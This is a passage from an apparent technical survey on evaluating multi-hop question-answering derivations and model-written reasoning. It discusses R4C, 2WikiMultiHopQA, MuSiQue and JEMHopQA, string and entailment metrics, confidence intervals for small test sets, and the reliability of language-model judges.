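The order of the steps doesn't count either, because R4C treats a derivation as a set. This does little harm with two steps, which a reader can easily put in order. Order matters more in long arguments, where a step may assume what a later one is supposed to establish. *Reasoning Graph-Structured Question Answering* (2026) introduces a dataset that records reasoning as graphs, in which links between passages represent the logical flow. In the benchmark *Omanic* (2026), annotators check the chains behind four-hop questions for gaps and circular reasoning. R4C's metric would miss both faults if the individual steps resembled those of a reference.

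A model can also produce the right triples without being able to use the facts in them. Ho and colleagues tested this on 2WikiMultiHopQA by changing the questions. They reversed comparison questions, for example by asking who was born later instead of first, and replaced other questions with one of their sub-questions. A model that had written that the father of Charles of Valois was Philip III of France might then be asked who Charles's father was.

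One version of their model, trained on answers and triples, got the triples right for 6,851 of 12,576 questions. It answered the changed question correctly in 32.8% of these cases and, calculating from the same counts, in 32.5% of the cases where its triples were wrong. For this version, then, a correct derivation barely predicted whether the model could answer a question about the same facts. A second version, also trained on supporting sentences, did somewhat better with right triples (37.5%) than with wrong ones (30.7%). Ho and colleagues point out that the model learned triples by labelling pairs of entities, not by answering questions, which may explain why the knowledge didn't carry over to the changed questions.

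### Alternatives to comparing strings

The simplest repair is to treat known paraphrases as the same relation. Ho and colleagues grouped similar phrases, such as "is in" and "is located in", before training their model, which reduced R4C's 4,791 relations to 2,526. This removes many false penalties but also removes information. For example, they merged "is the second book by" with "is a book by", though a question might be about the second book.

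A fixed list of relations prevents mismatches caused by paraphrase, but names can still differ from the reference. In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, graduate students wrote evidence triples for 100 questions, choosing relations from a list. Their average F1 was only 75.6, and their triples matched the reference set exactly for 57.7% of the questions. The paper suggests that the mismatches came mainly from names, since a person can have several names in Wikidata and the reference contains only one.

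In some subjects, a program can test directly whether two derivations are equivalent. *Annotating Derivations* (Upadhyay and Chang, 2016) presents an algorithm that does this for algebra word problems, where a derivation shows how the equations follow from the problem. A program can't test derivations in English this way, because English lacks algebra's exact rules for equivalence and a relation such as "is former of" has no agreed meaning.

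Embedding similarity is a more flexible option. A language model converts each phrase into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and phrases used in similar ways get similar numbers. This should give "is in" and "is located in" similar embeddings. It is less certain to separate "was born in" from "was not born in", since the two phrases share most of their words and their topic. It could also confuse two earls in the same family, because texts describe them in similar terms.

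Entailment models are better suited to the purpose because they estimate whether one text follows from another, which doesn't require a reference derivation. An evaluator could use one to check whether the passages support each step, and then whether the steps together support the answer. In principle, these two checks would catch the false Gossard derivation and accept a correct one that no annotator thought of. The first check should use both paragraphs, not just the sentence cited for the step. Otherwise it would reject the step that makes Wood the singer of Malfunkshun, because the cited sentence refers to Malfunkshun only as "the band".

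It is less clear how reliable these models are on short triples. *Kastor* (2025), which concerns the extraction of relations from text, uses an entailment model and another model, Triplet Critic, to estimate whether a text contains the information in a set of triples. Both give scores between 0 and 1. On one dataset the entailment model averaged 0.42 and Triplet Critic 0.91. On another they averaged 0.59 and 0.75. The two models therefore give different estimates of how well the texts support the triples, and even rank the datasets in opposite order. We can't tell from the averages alone which model is right, so an evaluator who replaced edit distance with either of them might remove a known error but introduce an unknown one.

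A large language model could also compare a derivation with the references, or judge it directly against the passages. It would probably recognise the paraphrases and negations that edit distance gets wrong, but it would make other errors. Researchers have studied these errors mostly on free-text reasoning, and there seems to be no evidence on how well such models judge R4C's triples.

R4C's data could be used to test any replacement metric with little effort. The three references for a question are natural paraphrases of one another, so a good metric should give each a high score against the other two. An evaluator could then corrupt one reference by inserting "not", swapping two names or deleting the step that contains the answer. The metric should score the corrupted copy lower than the untouched references, which edit distance often fails to do. This test would not show whether a metric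 can recognise an unusual but valid derivation, so people would still have to judge some outputs.

Until someone runs such a comparison, the existing metric is best treated as a rough measure of resemblance. Its entity and relation scores are more informative than the full score, because a model with high entity scores and low relation scores may just phrase things differently. Even with these scores, someone should read a sample of the derivations before drawing conclusions about the model's reasoning.

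### Scores for current models

There seem to be no published R4C scores for current language models. In early 2026, the official leaderboard kept by Inoue and colleagues still listed only people, CORE and IE, all dated May 2020. CORE and IE appear only in the setting where a system receives the correct supporting sentences. The full setting, where a system has to find the evidence itself, lists only the human score.

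Researchers have used the dataset for other purposes. *Iteratively Prompt Pre-trained Language Models for Chain of Thought* (2022) uses it as one of three datasets for multi-step reasoning, and allows four steps per question because more than 99% of examples need no more. Ho and colleagues used the dataset for training and evaluation, but with a single reference and their own grouping of relations. Neither use produced a leaderboard entry.

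A current model would very likely beat CORE, which cannot choose the subject of a sentence. Whether it would reach 75.6 is harder to predict, because the score depends partly on how closely the model imitates the workers' phrasing. A few examples in the prompt could raise its score without changing its reasoning. The leaderboard also uses the public development set, so a model may have been trained on the reference derivations. Evaluators would need to check for both effects before treating a high score as evidence that the model reasons well.

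## What a small annotated set can support

R4C has 2,379 training questions and 2,209 test questions. Whether that is enough depends on whether an evaluator wants to train a model or test one.

### Training on R4C

Inoue and colleagues planned for a model to learn to answer questions from a large dataset first, and then learn to write derivations from R4C's training questions. They did not expect anyone to train a model on R4C alone. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, which introduced 2WikiMultiHopQA, objects that R4C is too small to train an end-to-end system, one that learns answers and explanations together. This was a fair objection for the models of 2020.

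It applies much less to current language models, which already read well and need examples mainly to show them the form of a derivation. In *Analysis of LLM's “Spurious” Correct Answers*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write derivations after showing it only five examples. Researchers who train a language model can also start with few examples. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) takes its first examples from 484 questions of the MuSiQue dataset, then has the model work through 1,536 more, one sub-question at a time. The total, about 2,000 questions, is smaller than R4C's training set.

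A question used for training can no longer be used for testing. Ho and colleagues moved 1,292 of R4C's development questions into the training set, which left only 917 to test on.

### How precise a test score is

R4C's development questions are a sample of the questions that someone could have asked, and another sample would give a slightly different score. For a measure that is either right or wrong, the usual 95% margin is

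margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. With p at 0.5 and n at 2,209, the margin is 0.021, or about 2 points either way. R4C's F1 scores give partial credit, so they vary less from question to question than all-or-nothing scores with the same average, and their margin is usually smaller.

Results for any one kind of question are less certain. For example, the development set has 604 derivations of four or more steps. Each question has three derivations, so that corresponds to about 201 questions, although the three workers did not always write the same number of steps. A model that gets half of these questions right could have a true rate from 43% to 57%. Reducing the margin from 7 points to 3 would take nearly 1,100 such questions.

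The table gives the margin at a rate of 50% for several test sets discussed in this section.

| Test set | Questions | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, development set | 12,576 | 0.9 |
| R4C, development set | 2,209 | 2.1 |
| R4C, as re-split by Ho and colleagues | 917 | 3.2 |
| REALHOP, questions from MuSiQue | 790 | 3.5 |
| R4C, long derivations only | about 201 | 6.9 |
| JEMHopQA, development set | 120 | 8.9 |
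| REALHOP, four-hop questions only | 116 | 9.1 |

An evaluator can compare two models more precisely than these margins suggest if both answer the same questions. Suppose model A scores 52% on R4C's development set and model B scores 50%. If they had answered separate samples of this size, the margin on the difference would be about 3 points, and the gap could be due to chance. If they answered the same questions, and only A was right on 6% and only B on 4%, the margin depends on the 10% of questions that only one model got right. It falls to 1.3 points, so the 2-point gap is probably real.

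### Checks on 50 or 100 items

The formula above is unreliable for small samples, especially when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of test sets with known true rates. The formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Bowyer et al. recommend the Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, or a Bayesian interval.

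The choice of confidence interval formula matters for R4C's check, in which two experts accepted 48 of 50 steps. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 90.6% to 101.4%, which has an impossible upper limit, while the Wilson interval is 86.5% to 98.9%.

Tao and colleagues checked their REALHOP benchmark in the same way. Two annotators reviewed 100 of its 790 questions built from MuSiQue, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 98 acceptable, which gives a Wilson interval of 93% to 99%. All 50 items sampled from another source, LongBench, also passed spot checks. The lower end of the Wilson interval for that result is 93%, whereas the usual formula gives a margin of zero, which would wrongly imply that every item is certain to be sound.

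R4C's human ceiling, an F1 of 75.6, is based on 100 questions. Inoue and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied. If the scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 4 points, so a model that scored 78 would not clearly have beaten people.

### What more questions of the same kind would not fix

Ten times as many questions would reduce R4C's margin of error to 0.7 points, but that margin would apply only to questions like those it already has. All of them come from HotpotQA and concern the opening paragraphs of English Wikipedia articles. A model could do well on them and still fail to connect two clauses of a contract or two pages of a medical record.

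About two-thirds of the derivations have just two steps, and the longer ones don't require evidence from more documents. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) counts one hop for each separate document a model takes evidence from. By that count, the five-step Malfunkshun derivation has only two hops, because every step comes from one of two paragraphs. R4C therefore can't show whether a model would fail when the evidence is spread over four documents.

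Adding more questions would also not make the three references for each question less alike. Even a fourth worker from the same group would more often reword an existing line of reasoning than add a new one.

### Generating questions from a knowledge base

2WikiMultiHopQA is 42 times the size of R4C because a program generated its 192,606 questions. The program combined summaries of Wikipedia articles with triples from Wikidata, which stores facts as subject, property and object.

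| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | 86,979 | Who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*? |
| Comparison | 57,989 | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? |
| Bridge-comparison | 40,160 | Which film has the director who was born first, *La La Land* or *Tenet*? |
| Inference | 7,478 | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? |

To write the first of these questions, the program would:

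1. Pick an entity and one of its triples: (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment).
2. Find a triple that begins where the first one ends: (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger).
3. Check the articles. The one on the film must mention Summit Entertainment but not Eichinger, and the one on Summit Entertainment must mention Eichinger but not the film.
4. Fill in a template. The two triples become the evidence, and the supporting fact in each article is the first sentence that mentions the triple's object.

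Inference questions also use one of 28 logical rules that the dataset's creators checked by hand. One rule is that the father of someone's mother is that person's maternal grandfather. The program can then generate a question about Lincoln's maternal grandfather without mentioning his mother. As *ConRAG* (2026) points out, such a question gives no hint of the bridge entity.

The third step is meant to prevent questions from being answerable with a single article, and the creators also removed comparison templates that one article could answer. Even so, when they trained a single-hop model on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, it solved 154,878 of the questions, about 80%. They put all of these into the training set and drew the development and test sets from the remaining questions. The model probably solved so many because template questions are repetitive. For example, Ho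 and colleagues found that the answers to comparison questions are mostly in an article's first sentence, and a model can learn that pattern without learning to compare anything.

### Scores on 2WikiMultiHopQA

The dataset's joint score has three parts:

joint precision = answer precision × supporting-fact precision × evidence precision

joint recall = answer recall × supporting-fact recall × evidence recall

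Joint F1 is the harmonic mean of joint precision and joint recall, which are each the product of the scores for the answer, supporting sentences and derivation. A model that gives the right answer and the right sentences but only one of two triples, plus one wrong triple, has a joint F1 of 1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. Moderate errors lower the product sharply, so a model that scores 0.8 on all three parts gets only 0.51.

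The table gives F1 scores for the baseline and for graduate students who annotated 100 questions. The baseline is HotpotQA's, with a component added for triples. The upper bound uses the best of three students' responses to each question.

| | Answer | Supporting facts | Evidence triples | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, test set | 43.93 | 65.26 | 14.94 | 5.41 |
| Human average | 82.34 | 92.63 | 75.63 | 66.69 |
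| Human upper bound | 91.79 | 93.75 | 78.81 | 75.25 |

The baseline was far better at finding sentences than at writing triples. Its creators took this as a sign that, of the two tasks, only writing triples tests reasoning, but people also did much worse on triples, and the best of three students reached only 78.81.

The main reason is probably that evidence F1 requires an exact match, even for people with several names in Wikidata. If a student writes one of two triples with another valid name, the score drops from 1 to 0.5. R4C's edit distance is too lenient, and gives a score of 0.97 to the wrong Earl of Exeter.

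By 2023, the model that Ho and colleagues trained on this dataset had a triple F1 of about 77 on the development set, slightly above the students' average. It was trained on 167,454 examples of the names and relations that the references use, while the students had only a list of relations. The model may have learned the dataset's conventions better than the students did without being better at reading.

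### When the text and the triple disagree

The program checks that a sentence mentions the triple's object, but not that it states the relation. For example, one Wikidata triple lists Hrant Dink as Rakel Dink's spouse. The matching sentence calls Rakel Dink a human rights activist and head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, but a reader can't tell from this that the two were married.

The creators removed some of these cases with simple rules, but found 8 more in a sample of 100 training questions. The Wilson interval for the true rate is 4% to 15%, which would mean between 7,000 and 25,000 faulty questions in the training data. A model trained on them learns to state relations that the text does not support, which is the kind of error a derivation benchmark is meant to detect.

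### Composing questions from simpler ones

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) builds multi-hop questions from questions that people had asked about a single paragraph, drawn from five existing datasets. It joins two questions when the answer to the first is a named entity in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" become "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" Longer chains and branches give questions of up to four hops.

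They didn't accept every such pair because a model can sometimes do better by skipping the earlier hops. Suppose a model answers each hop correctly with probability p, and answers the last hop correctly with probability r when it doesn't know the earlier answers. Following all k hops succeeds with probability p^k, which is 0.66 when p is 0.9 and there are four hops. If r is 0.7, the model does better by skipping the first three. A good multi-hop question therefore needs r to be below p^k.

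Trivedi and colleagues tested this by hiding the linking name. They gave trained models the second question as "Who succeeded ___?", along with its paragraph and nine distractors, and discarded the question if the models could still answer it. They kept only 26.5% of the second questions. They also discarded first questions that models could answer without any text.

Seventeen crowdworkers then turned the chains into natural questions, for about $11,000 in total. The final set has 24,814 questions, each with 20 paragraphs. People scored an answer F1 of 78.0 on a sample, while the best model in the paper scored 49.8. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the same group of workers scored 83.2 and the best model 79.8. A one-paragraph reader scored about 30 points lower on MuSiQue than on the earlier datasets, so the filtering seems to have worked, at least against the models of the time.

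The creators also tried to keep the training questions from overlapping with the test questions, including their sub-questions and intermediate answers. They mostly succeeded, but *Compositional Self-Improvement* had to exclude 22 training questions that matched a development question or sub-question.

MuSiQue records the reasoning for each question as a list of sub-questions, each with its answer and one supporting paragraph. This list is more informative than a set of sentences, and people wrote many of the original questions from the text. But it is not a set of derivations that a program could compare with a model's. Ho and colleagues found triples for only 212 of the 2,417 development questions, too few for their purposes.

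### Correcting a small set by hand

The Japanese dataset JEMHopQA has only 1,179 questions, each with a derivation written as triples. Its creators divided the work into three tasks: writing triples, writing compositional questions from them, and writing comparison questions. Crowdworkers did most of the work, with some help from GPT-3.5. The creators then corrected 576 questions (49%) by hand before releasing the set.

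石井, 井之上 and colleagues (2025) found many remaining errors in a second round of checks, reported in their presentation *日本語マルチホップQAデータセット JEMHopQA作成時のエラー分析および修正版公開のお知らせ*. Among the 120 development questions, they checked those that models never got right and corrected 7. Those errors could have lowered a perfect model's score by almost 6 points. They also used two OpenAI models to look for mistakes. One flagged 21 training questions, of which 15 needed correction, and the other flagged 14 questions across the whole set, of which 12 did. The two models found different kinds of errors, so either one alone would have missed some.

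Some of the faults were slips, such as a worker swapping the dates in a question about which of two anime series was broadcast first, which reversed the answer. Others were errors in Wikipedia, such as an article that gives 2010 as the year a motorway was designated, when official documents give 1971. A derivation that gives 2010 is false but faithful to the article. In a reading test, derivations should be judged against the article, because a model that "corrects" the year is not using the text it received.

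### Inferring the evidence from a model's confidence

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, tried to do without human evidence marks altogether. They begin with the sentence that contains the answer and add others one at a time. For each candidate, they calculate

score = confidence in the answer given only the chosen sentences and the candidate − confidence given the full text without them

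and add the candidate with the highest score. They stop when the best score is negative or after five rounds.

Suppose they start with sentence 1 of the Malfunkshun example. If sentences 1 and 2 alone give the answer a probability of 0.7, and the text without them gives it 0.1, sentence 2 scores 0.6. If the figures for sentence 3 are 0.35 and 0.15, it scores 0.2, so they add sentence 2 first.

On HotpotQA's training questions, this method found 87% of the sentences that annotators had marked, and 61% of the sentences it chose were marked ones. Lee and colleagues then trained a model to be confident when it had all the evidence and less confident when it had the answer sentence without the rest of it. Their test included 1,653 hard questions, on which a one-paragraph reader scores zero. Training with the inferred labels raised the model's F1 from 66.4 to 70.2 on all questions and from 40.8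 to 44.6 on the hard ones.

The labels are useful for training but make poor references for a test, because they record what one model relied on, including any shortcut it took. When Lee and colleagues took labels from a model trained on single paragraphs, agreement with the human marks fell from an F1 of 69 to 57. The method also relies on some annotation, since it uses HotpotQA's record of which two paragraphs are gold. It labels sentences but not the relations between them, which would still need another source.

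### Whether training on derivations helps

Larger sets of derivations would be more useful if training on them made models better readers. Ho and colleagues tested this by training the same model in four ways on R4C's questions and on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The first two columns give answer F1. The last two show how much exact match fell on 2WikiMultiHopQA when the researchers added an unrelated sentence to each paragraph and when they changed the questions.

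| Trained on | R4C questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Fall with added sentence | Fall with changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 66.4 | 77.9 | 13.4% | 48.5% |
| Answers and sentences | 69.0 | 78.7 | 11.0% | 53.0% |
| Answers and triples | 69.1 | 78.2 | 7.7% | 54.8% |
| All three | 69.4 | 79.4 | 8.9% | 53.6% |

Answers improved by 3.0 points on R4C's questions and 1.5 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA. Sentences alone brought most of the gain on R4C, and adding triples brought only another 0.4 points. In exact match, the whole gain was 1.85 points, or 17 of the 917 test questions.

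The added sentence was meant to disrupt the shortcut of looking for the answer at the start of a paragraph. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, models trained on triples clearly relied on this shortcut less. On R4C's questions the results were mixed. The answers-only model's score fell by 3.0%, and the score of the model trained on answers, supporting sentences and triples fell by 5.1%. When the added sentence was about the paragraph's subject, the scores fell by 4.0% and 1.3% respectively. Ho and colleagues suggest that the model's triples on R4C were too poor to help, or that these questions have less of this bias.

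Training on derivations did not reliably help with changed questions, such as asking who was born later instead of first. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the answers-only model's score fell least. Ho and colleagues had 659 changed versions of R4C's questions. The model trained on answers and triples got 42.8% of them right, against 40.4% for the answers-only model. On the 134 that crowdworkers had validated, however, it got 37 right and the answers-only model got 50. The evidence so far suggests that derivations help a little on familiar questions, but that the benefit does not carry over reliably to new ones. These were fairly small models from before 2023, and a current language model might make better use of the same data.

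### Size or fidelity to the text

2WikiMultiHopQA's large development set reduces sampling error to less than a point, but it doesn't reduce the errors in the labels. If about 8% of its questions have a triple that the text doesn't support, a model that states only what the text supports could lose several points. A one-point lead on this dataset may therefore exceed sampling error and still mean only that one model guesses more often at what Wikidata contains.

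R4C is not obviously cleaner when measured the same way. If 4% of its steps don't follow from their sentences, as the check on 50 steps suggests, then about 8% of its two-step derivations contain such a step (1 − 0.96²). Both estimates come from small samples. The errors differ in kind, though. R4C's workers paraphrased sentences, so their typical error is a loose paraphrase, such as "is from" for "is based in". In 2WikiMultiHopQA, a program took a fact and looked for a sentence that mentioned it, so the text may not contain the fact at all. A bad step in R4C also does less harm, because the question has two other references.

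Size matters more for training, where a model can tolerate some bad labels. R4C's derivations are the better reference for testing whether a model reasons from the text, even though there are fewer of them. If an evaluator needs longer derivations, they could use 2WikiMultiHopQA's bridge-comparison questions, which each draw on four articles, and have people check the triples against the text. If the checkers rejected 8%, they would need to check about 1,100 questions to get 1,000 sound ones, enough for a margin of error of 3 points.

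## Judging the reasoning that language models write

Current language models write out their reasoning without training on derivations like R4C's. A short instruction is usually enough, and reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering, need none. An evaluator can therefore get reasoning steps easily, but must judge them as free text, without R4C's fixed slots and usually without a reference to compare them with.

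### Checking a chain of steps

Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, set out a procedure for people to follow. Adapted to a reading test, it goes like this:

1. Split the text into steps that each make one claim.
2. Set aside any step that is irrelevant to the question. It does no harm to the argument.
3. Sort the other steps into facts, inferences from earlier steps, and mixtures of the two.
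4. Check each fact against the passages, which may support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or not mention it.
5. Check that each inference follows from the earlier steps, assuming for the moment that those steps are true.
6. Check that the steps together lead to the model's answer.
7. Record separately whether the answer is right and whether the steps are.

The assumption in the fifth check separates errors of fact from errors of inference, so the argument that reaches Malfunkshun through Stone Gossard fails only the fourth check.

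Jacovi and colleagues had annotators apply the procedure to answers from three older language models, with Wikipedia paragraphs as evidence. Among 1,002 chains on which the annotators mostly agreed, 77.3% contained a fact that the evidence did not fully support, and only 18.5% contained a faulty inference. The researchers examined 40 of the unsupported facts and found that 19 were false. Most of the others were true, but the search had found irrelevant or incomplete evidence for them. Such true statements would still fail the check in a reading test, where only the passages count.

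The annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for inferences. Automatic checkers did better when they judged one step at a time. Google's PaLM 2 scored 61.9 when it gave a single verdict on a whole chain, and 76.4 when a program combined its verdicts on the individual steps. The score is the average of the F1 for correct chains and the F1 for incorrect ones. Of the systems tested, a smaller entailment model was the best at checking facts (88.4) and the worst at checking inferences (47.3). An entailment model that does the fourth check well may therefore be unreliable for the fifth.

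### Mistakes that the model takes back

Jacovi and colleagues count a chain of reasoning as correct only if every relevant step is correct. This rule suits their chains, which average 3.4 steps, but not the output of a reasoning model, which may include ideas that the model later abandons. One such model, QwQ-32B, wrote an average of 456 steps per mathematics competition problem.

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 model-written texts into graphs that link each step to the later steps that build on it. Language models drew most of the graphs and judged whether the steps were correct. In the reasoning models' texts, 79.6% of the wrong steps never fed into a final answer, 14.4% fed into a wrong answer, and 6.0% fed into a right one.

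It therefore makes sense to trace back from the answer to the steps it rests on and check those. If a model first names Gossard, then corrects this to Wood, the name in the text, and continues with Wood, its argument is sound. The exact percentages may not apply to reading tests, because they come from texts about mathematics, science and debating topics.

### Right answers with wrong derivations

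Ishii and colleagues counted how often GPT-4 gave a right answer with a wrong derivation. They used 100 questions with R4C derivations, 100 from 2WikiMultiHopQA and the 120 development questions of JEMHopQA. GPT-4 received the question and some worked examples but no passages, and wrote its reasoning as triples. The researchers judged the triples by hand and accepted any wording that was correct and sufficient, which avoids the faults of R4C's string metric. The table gives percentages of all questions, except in the last row, which is calculated from the other rows.

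| | R4C | 2WikiMultiHopQA | JEMHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right derivation | 50.0 | 39.0 | 47.5 |
| Right answer, wrong derivation | 8.0 | 18.0 | 15.8 |
| Wrong answer, right derivation | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Wrong answer, wrong derivation | 41.0 | 43.0 | 34.1 |
| Wrong derivations among right answers | 13.8 | 31.6 | 25.0 |

GPT-4 almost never drew a wrong conclusion from correct facts. Its errors were in the facts, and some did not affect the answer. Asked whether Ivan Foster or Ian Paisley was born first, it gave Foster's birth year as 1934 instead of 1943. Paisley was born in 1926, so the answer was still right. In another case, it gave the wrong name for Ernest Gottlieb's father but the right birthplace.

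Comparison questions, including those that first require finding a bridge entity, produced more than 90% of these cases. That explains much of the difference between the datasets, since only about a fifth of the R4C questions were comparisons. In a separate set of 30 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA that compare numbers or dates, 14 of the 26 right answers had a wrong derivation. This is partly due to chance, because a model that guesses which of two people was born first will be right half the time. An evaluator could reduce the problem by asking for both birth years as well as the name.

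These samples are small. With 57 right answers on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the true share of wrong derivations could be from about 21% to 44%. The rates would probably be lower in a reading test, where the model can look up a birth year instead of remembering it.

### Reasoning that visits too many documents

*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* examines models that do receive the passages. Its annotators studied responses from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and four smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, on questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. They compared the documents each response drew on with the documents the question required, and put the response in one of seven categories:

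- the right number of hops, all correct;
- the right number, some incorrect;
- too few, but all correct;
- too few, some incorrect;
- all the required hops, followed by irrelevant ones;
- irrelevant hops before or among the required ones;
- a misread question.

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, most models had the right hops in around 80% of their responses. Extra hops were the most common fault overall, especially on HotpotQA, where distractors share the question's vocabulary. The smaller models had more difficulty with questions that required more hops. One with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had the right hops for 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions.

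The annotators separately marked "overthinking", such as checking the same entity more than twice or adding background that did not advance the argument. Overthinking rates ranged from 12% to 41% on HotpotQA and from 37% to 62% on MuSiQue.

An extra hop is not necessarily an error. A reader who opens a distractor, sees that it concerns a different band and moves on has reasoned well, but the scheme would still count an irrelevant hop. The share of responses with exactly the right hops therefore measures efficiency as well as validity. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 answered MuSiQue questions very accurately while often departing from the expected path. An evaluator looking for right answers with wrong reasons should count a response only if the answer depends on a wrong hop.

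A person took about four minutes to sort a MuSiQue response, so the researchers also had GPT-4.1 mini sort responses, first listing the hops and then choosing a category. It was about 20 times faster. Its agreement with people varied with the model that had written the responses, from 65% to 76% on HotpotQA, 74% to 93% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47% to 78% on MuSiQue.

The high agreement on 2WikiMultiHopQA is limited evidence that the judge evaluates reasoning well. If people put 80% of a model's responses in the "all correct" category, a judge that put every response there would agree with them 80% of the time. HotpotQA and MuSiQue are better tests because the errors are more varied, and there the judge disagreed with people on at least a fifth of the responses.

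### Asking about each step separately

*Omanic* asks about the reasoning steps one at a time, which avoids free text. Each of its 967 questions comes with four sub-questions and their answers. The questions are multiple-choice and come without passages. One question asks about a political party in the country of the author of *Candida*. To answer it, a model has to identify Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate that seven people can form 35 different committees of three, and find the party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael.

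The table shows the percentage of correct choices for two models that wrote out their reasoning. Each sub-question included the correct answers to the previous ones.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

The last step was the hardest even though the models had the correct answers to the first three, so earlier mistakes cannot explain its difficulty, though they do add to it. When models answered without writing out their reasoning and had to rely on their own earlier answers, they got the last step wrong 33.0% of the time, 4.7 percentage points more often than when they had the correct earlier answers.

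Even when models knew the facts needed to answer all four sub-questions, they answered the whole question correctly only about 60% of the time without written reasoning. Writing out the reasoning raised this by 21.9 points, but it made almost no difference when models had missed three of the sub-questions.

*Omanic* scores a model's answers to separate questions, so these results show which facts the model lacks and whether it can combine the ones it has, but not whether the steps it wrote for the whole question were right. A model might correctly answer that Shaw wrote *Candida* and still choose Fine Gael because it is the best-known party on the list.

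### Training models to write checkable reasoning

Asking a model for reasoning that a program or person can check might make its answers worse, because the model has more rules to follow. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?* using reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses and training favours those that earn more reward.

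Liu and colleagues' models write a plan, a list of the documents they will use, the reasoning and the answer. A program rewards the correct format, the right documents and the right answer. Another language model judges whether the reasoning follows the plan, whether it cites only the listed documents, whether those documents support its claims, and whether the answer follows from the reasoning. Liu and colleagues call the share of responses that pass the judge's overall verdict "faithfulness". They use the word to mean that the text is consistent and supported by the documents, and say explicitly that the text need not show how the model computed its answer.

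The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters, in percent.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match before training | 56.5 | 57.9 | 35.8 |
| Exact match, trained without the judge | 62.5 | 76.5 | 51.5 |
| Exact match, trained with the judge | 64.1 | 78.2 | 53.1 |
| Passed the judge before training | 83.3 | 76.9 | 58.5 |
| Passed, trained without the judge | 94.8 | 94.7 | 82.0 |
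| Passed, trained with the judge | 96.3 | 96.8 | 83.9 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, and the reasoning became easier to verify. Most of both gains came from rewards a program can calculate, and adding the judge brought only about two more points. A version trained to give answers alone reached 59.8 on HotpotQA, so the written reasoning did not lower accuracy and may have raised it. However, that version also got no reward for choosing the right documents, which could account for some of the gap. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could not handle the full format, and its exact match on HotpotQA fell from 1.8 to 0.4.

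Liu and colleagues don't report how many right answers had faulty reasoning, but their figures set an upper limit. After training, the judge rejected only 3.7% of HotpotQA responses, so at most 3.7% can have combined a right answer with reasoning that the judge rejected. Before training, the limit was 16.7%.

The pass rate also depends on the format, so pass rates for different formats are not comparable. Before training, the same model passed 93.7% of the time on HotpotQA when it wrote only reasoning and an answer, because the judge had fewer links to check.

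The same judge supplied the reward during training and the scores afterwards, so the model may have learned to satisfy this particular judge. To address this, two annotators assessed 500 MuSiQue responses. They agreed with the judge on 93.0% of the individual checks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78. (Kappa corrects for chance agreement in much the same way as alpha.)

The judge was worse at catching failures than that average suggests. People found 108 responses in which the cited documents did not support the reasoning, and the judge passed 25 of them, nearly a quarter, even though it agreed with people on 91.6% of responses for this check.

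### How reliable language-model judges are

Newer judges agree well with people when grading answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol sorted four models' answers into three classes and matched human annotators 90% to 93% of the time, with a kappa between 0.82 and 0.88. It slightly overrated all four models, its own answers by 2.0 percentage points and the others' by 0.9 to 1.5. The difference is small enough to be chance, but judges are known to favour their own output.

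Reasoning steps are harder to judge than answers. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) notes that a judge must verify several claims and the connections between them, and questions whether a model can do this reliably if it cannot tell whether the answer is right. High agreement on answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge can assess a derivation.

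Researchers have described many biases in these judges. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) lists preferences for answers based on position, length or popularity, and suggests that judges are less affected by these cues when they reason before giving a verdict. Some of these biases now seem small. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured the preference for longer responses in 21 judges, on a scale where zero means no bias, and found no score above 0.011. However, it tested only one set of instructions, and the judges still differed greatly in quality. On a set of hard comparisons, kappa was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.61 for GPT-5.4 and 0.31 for the older GPT-4o.

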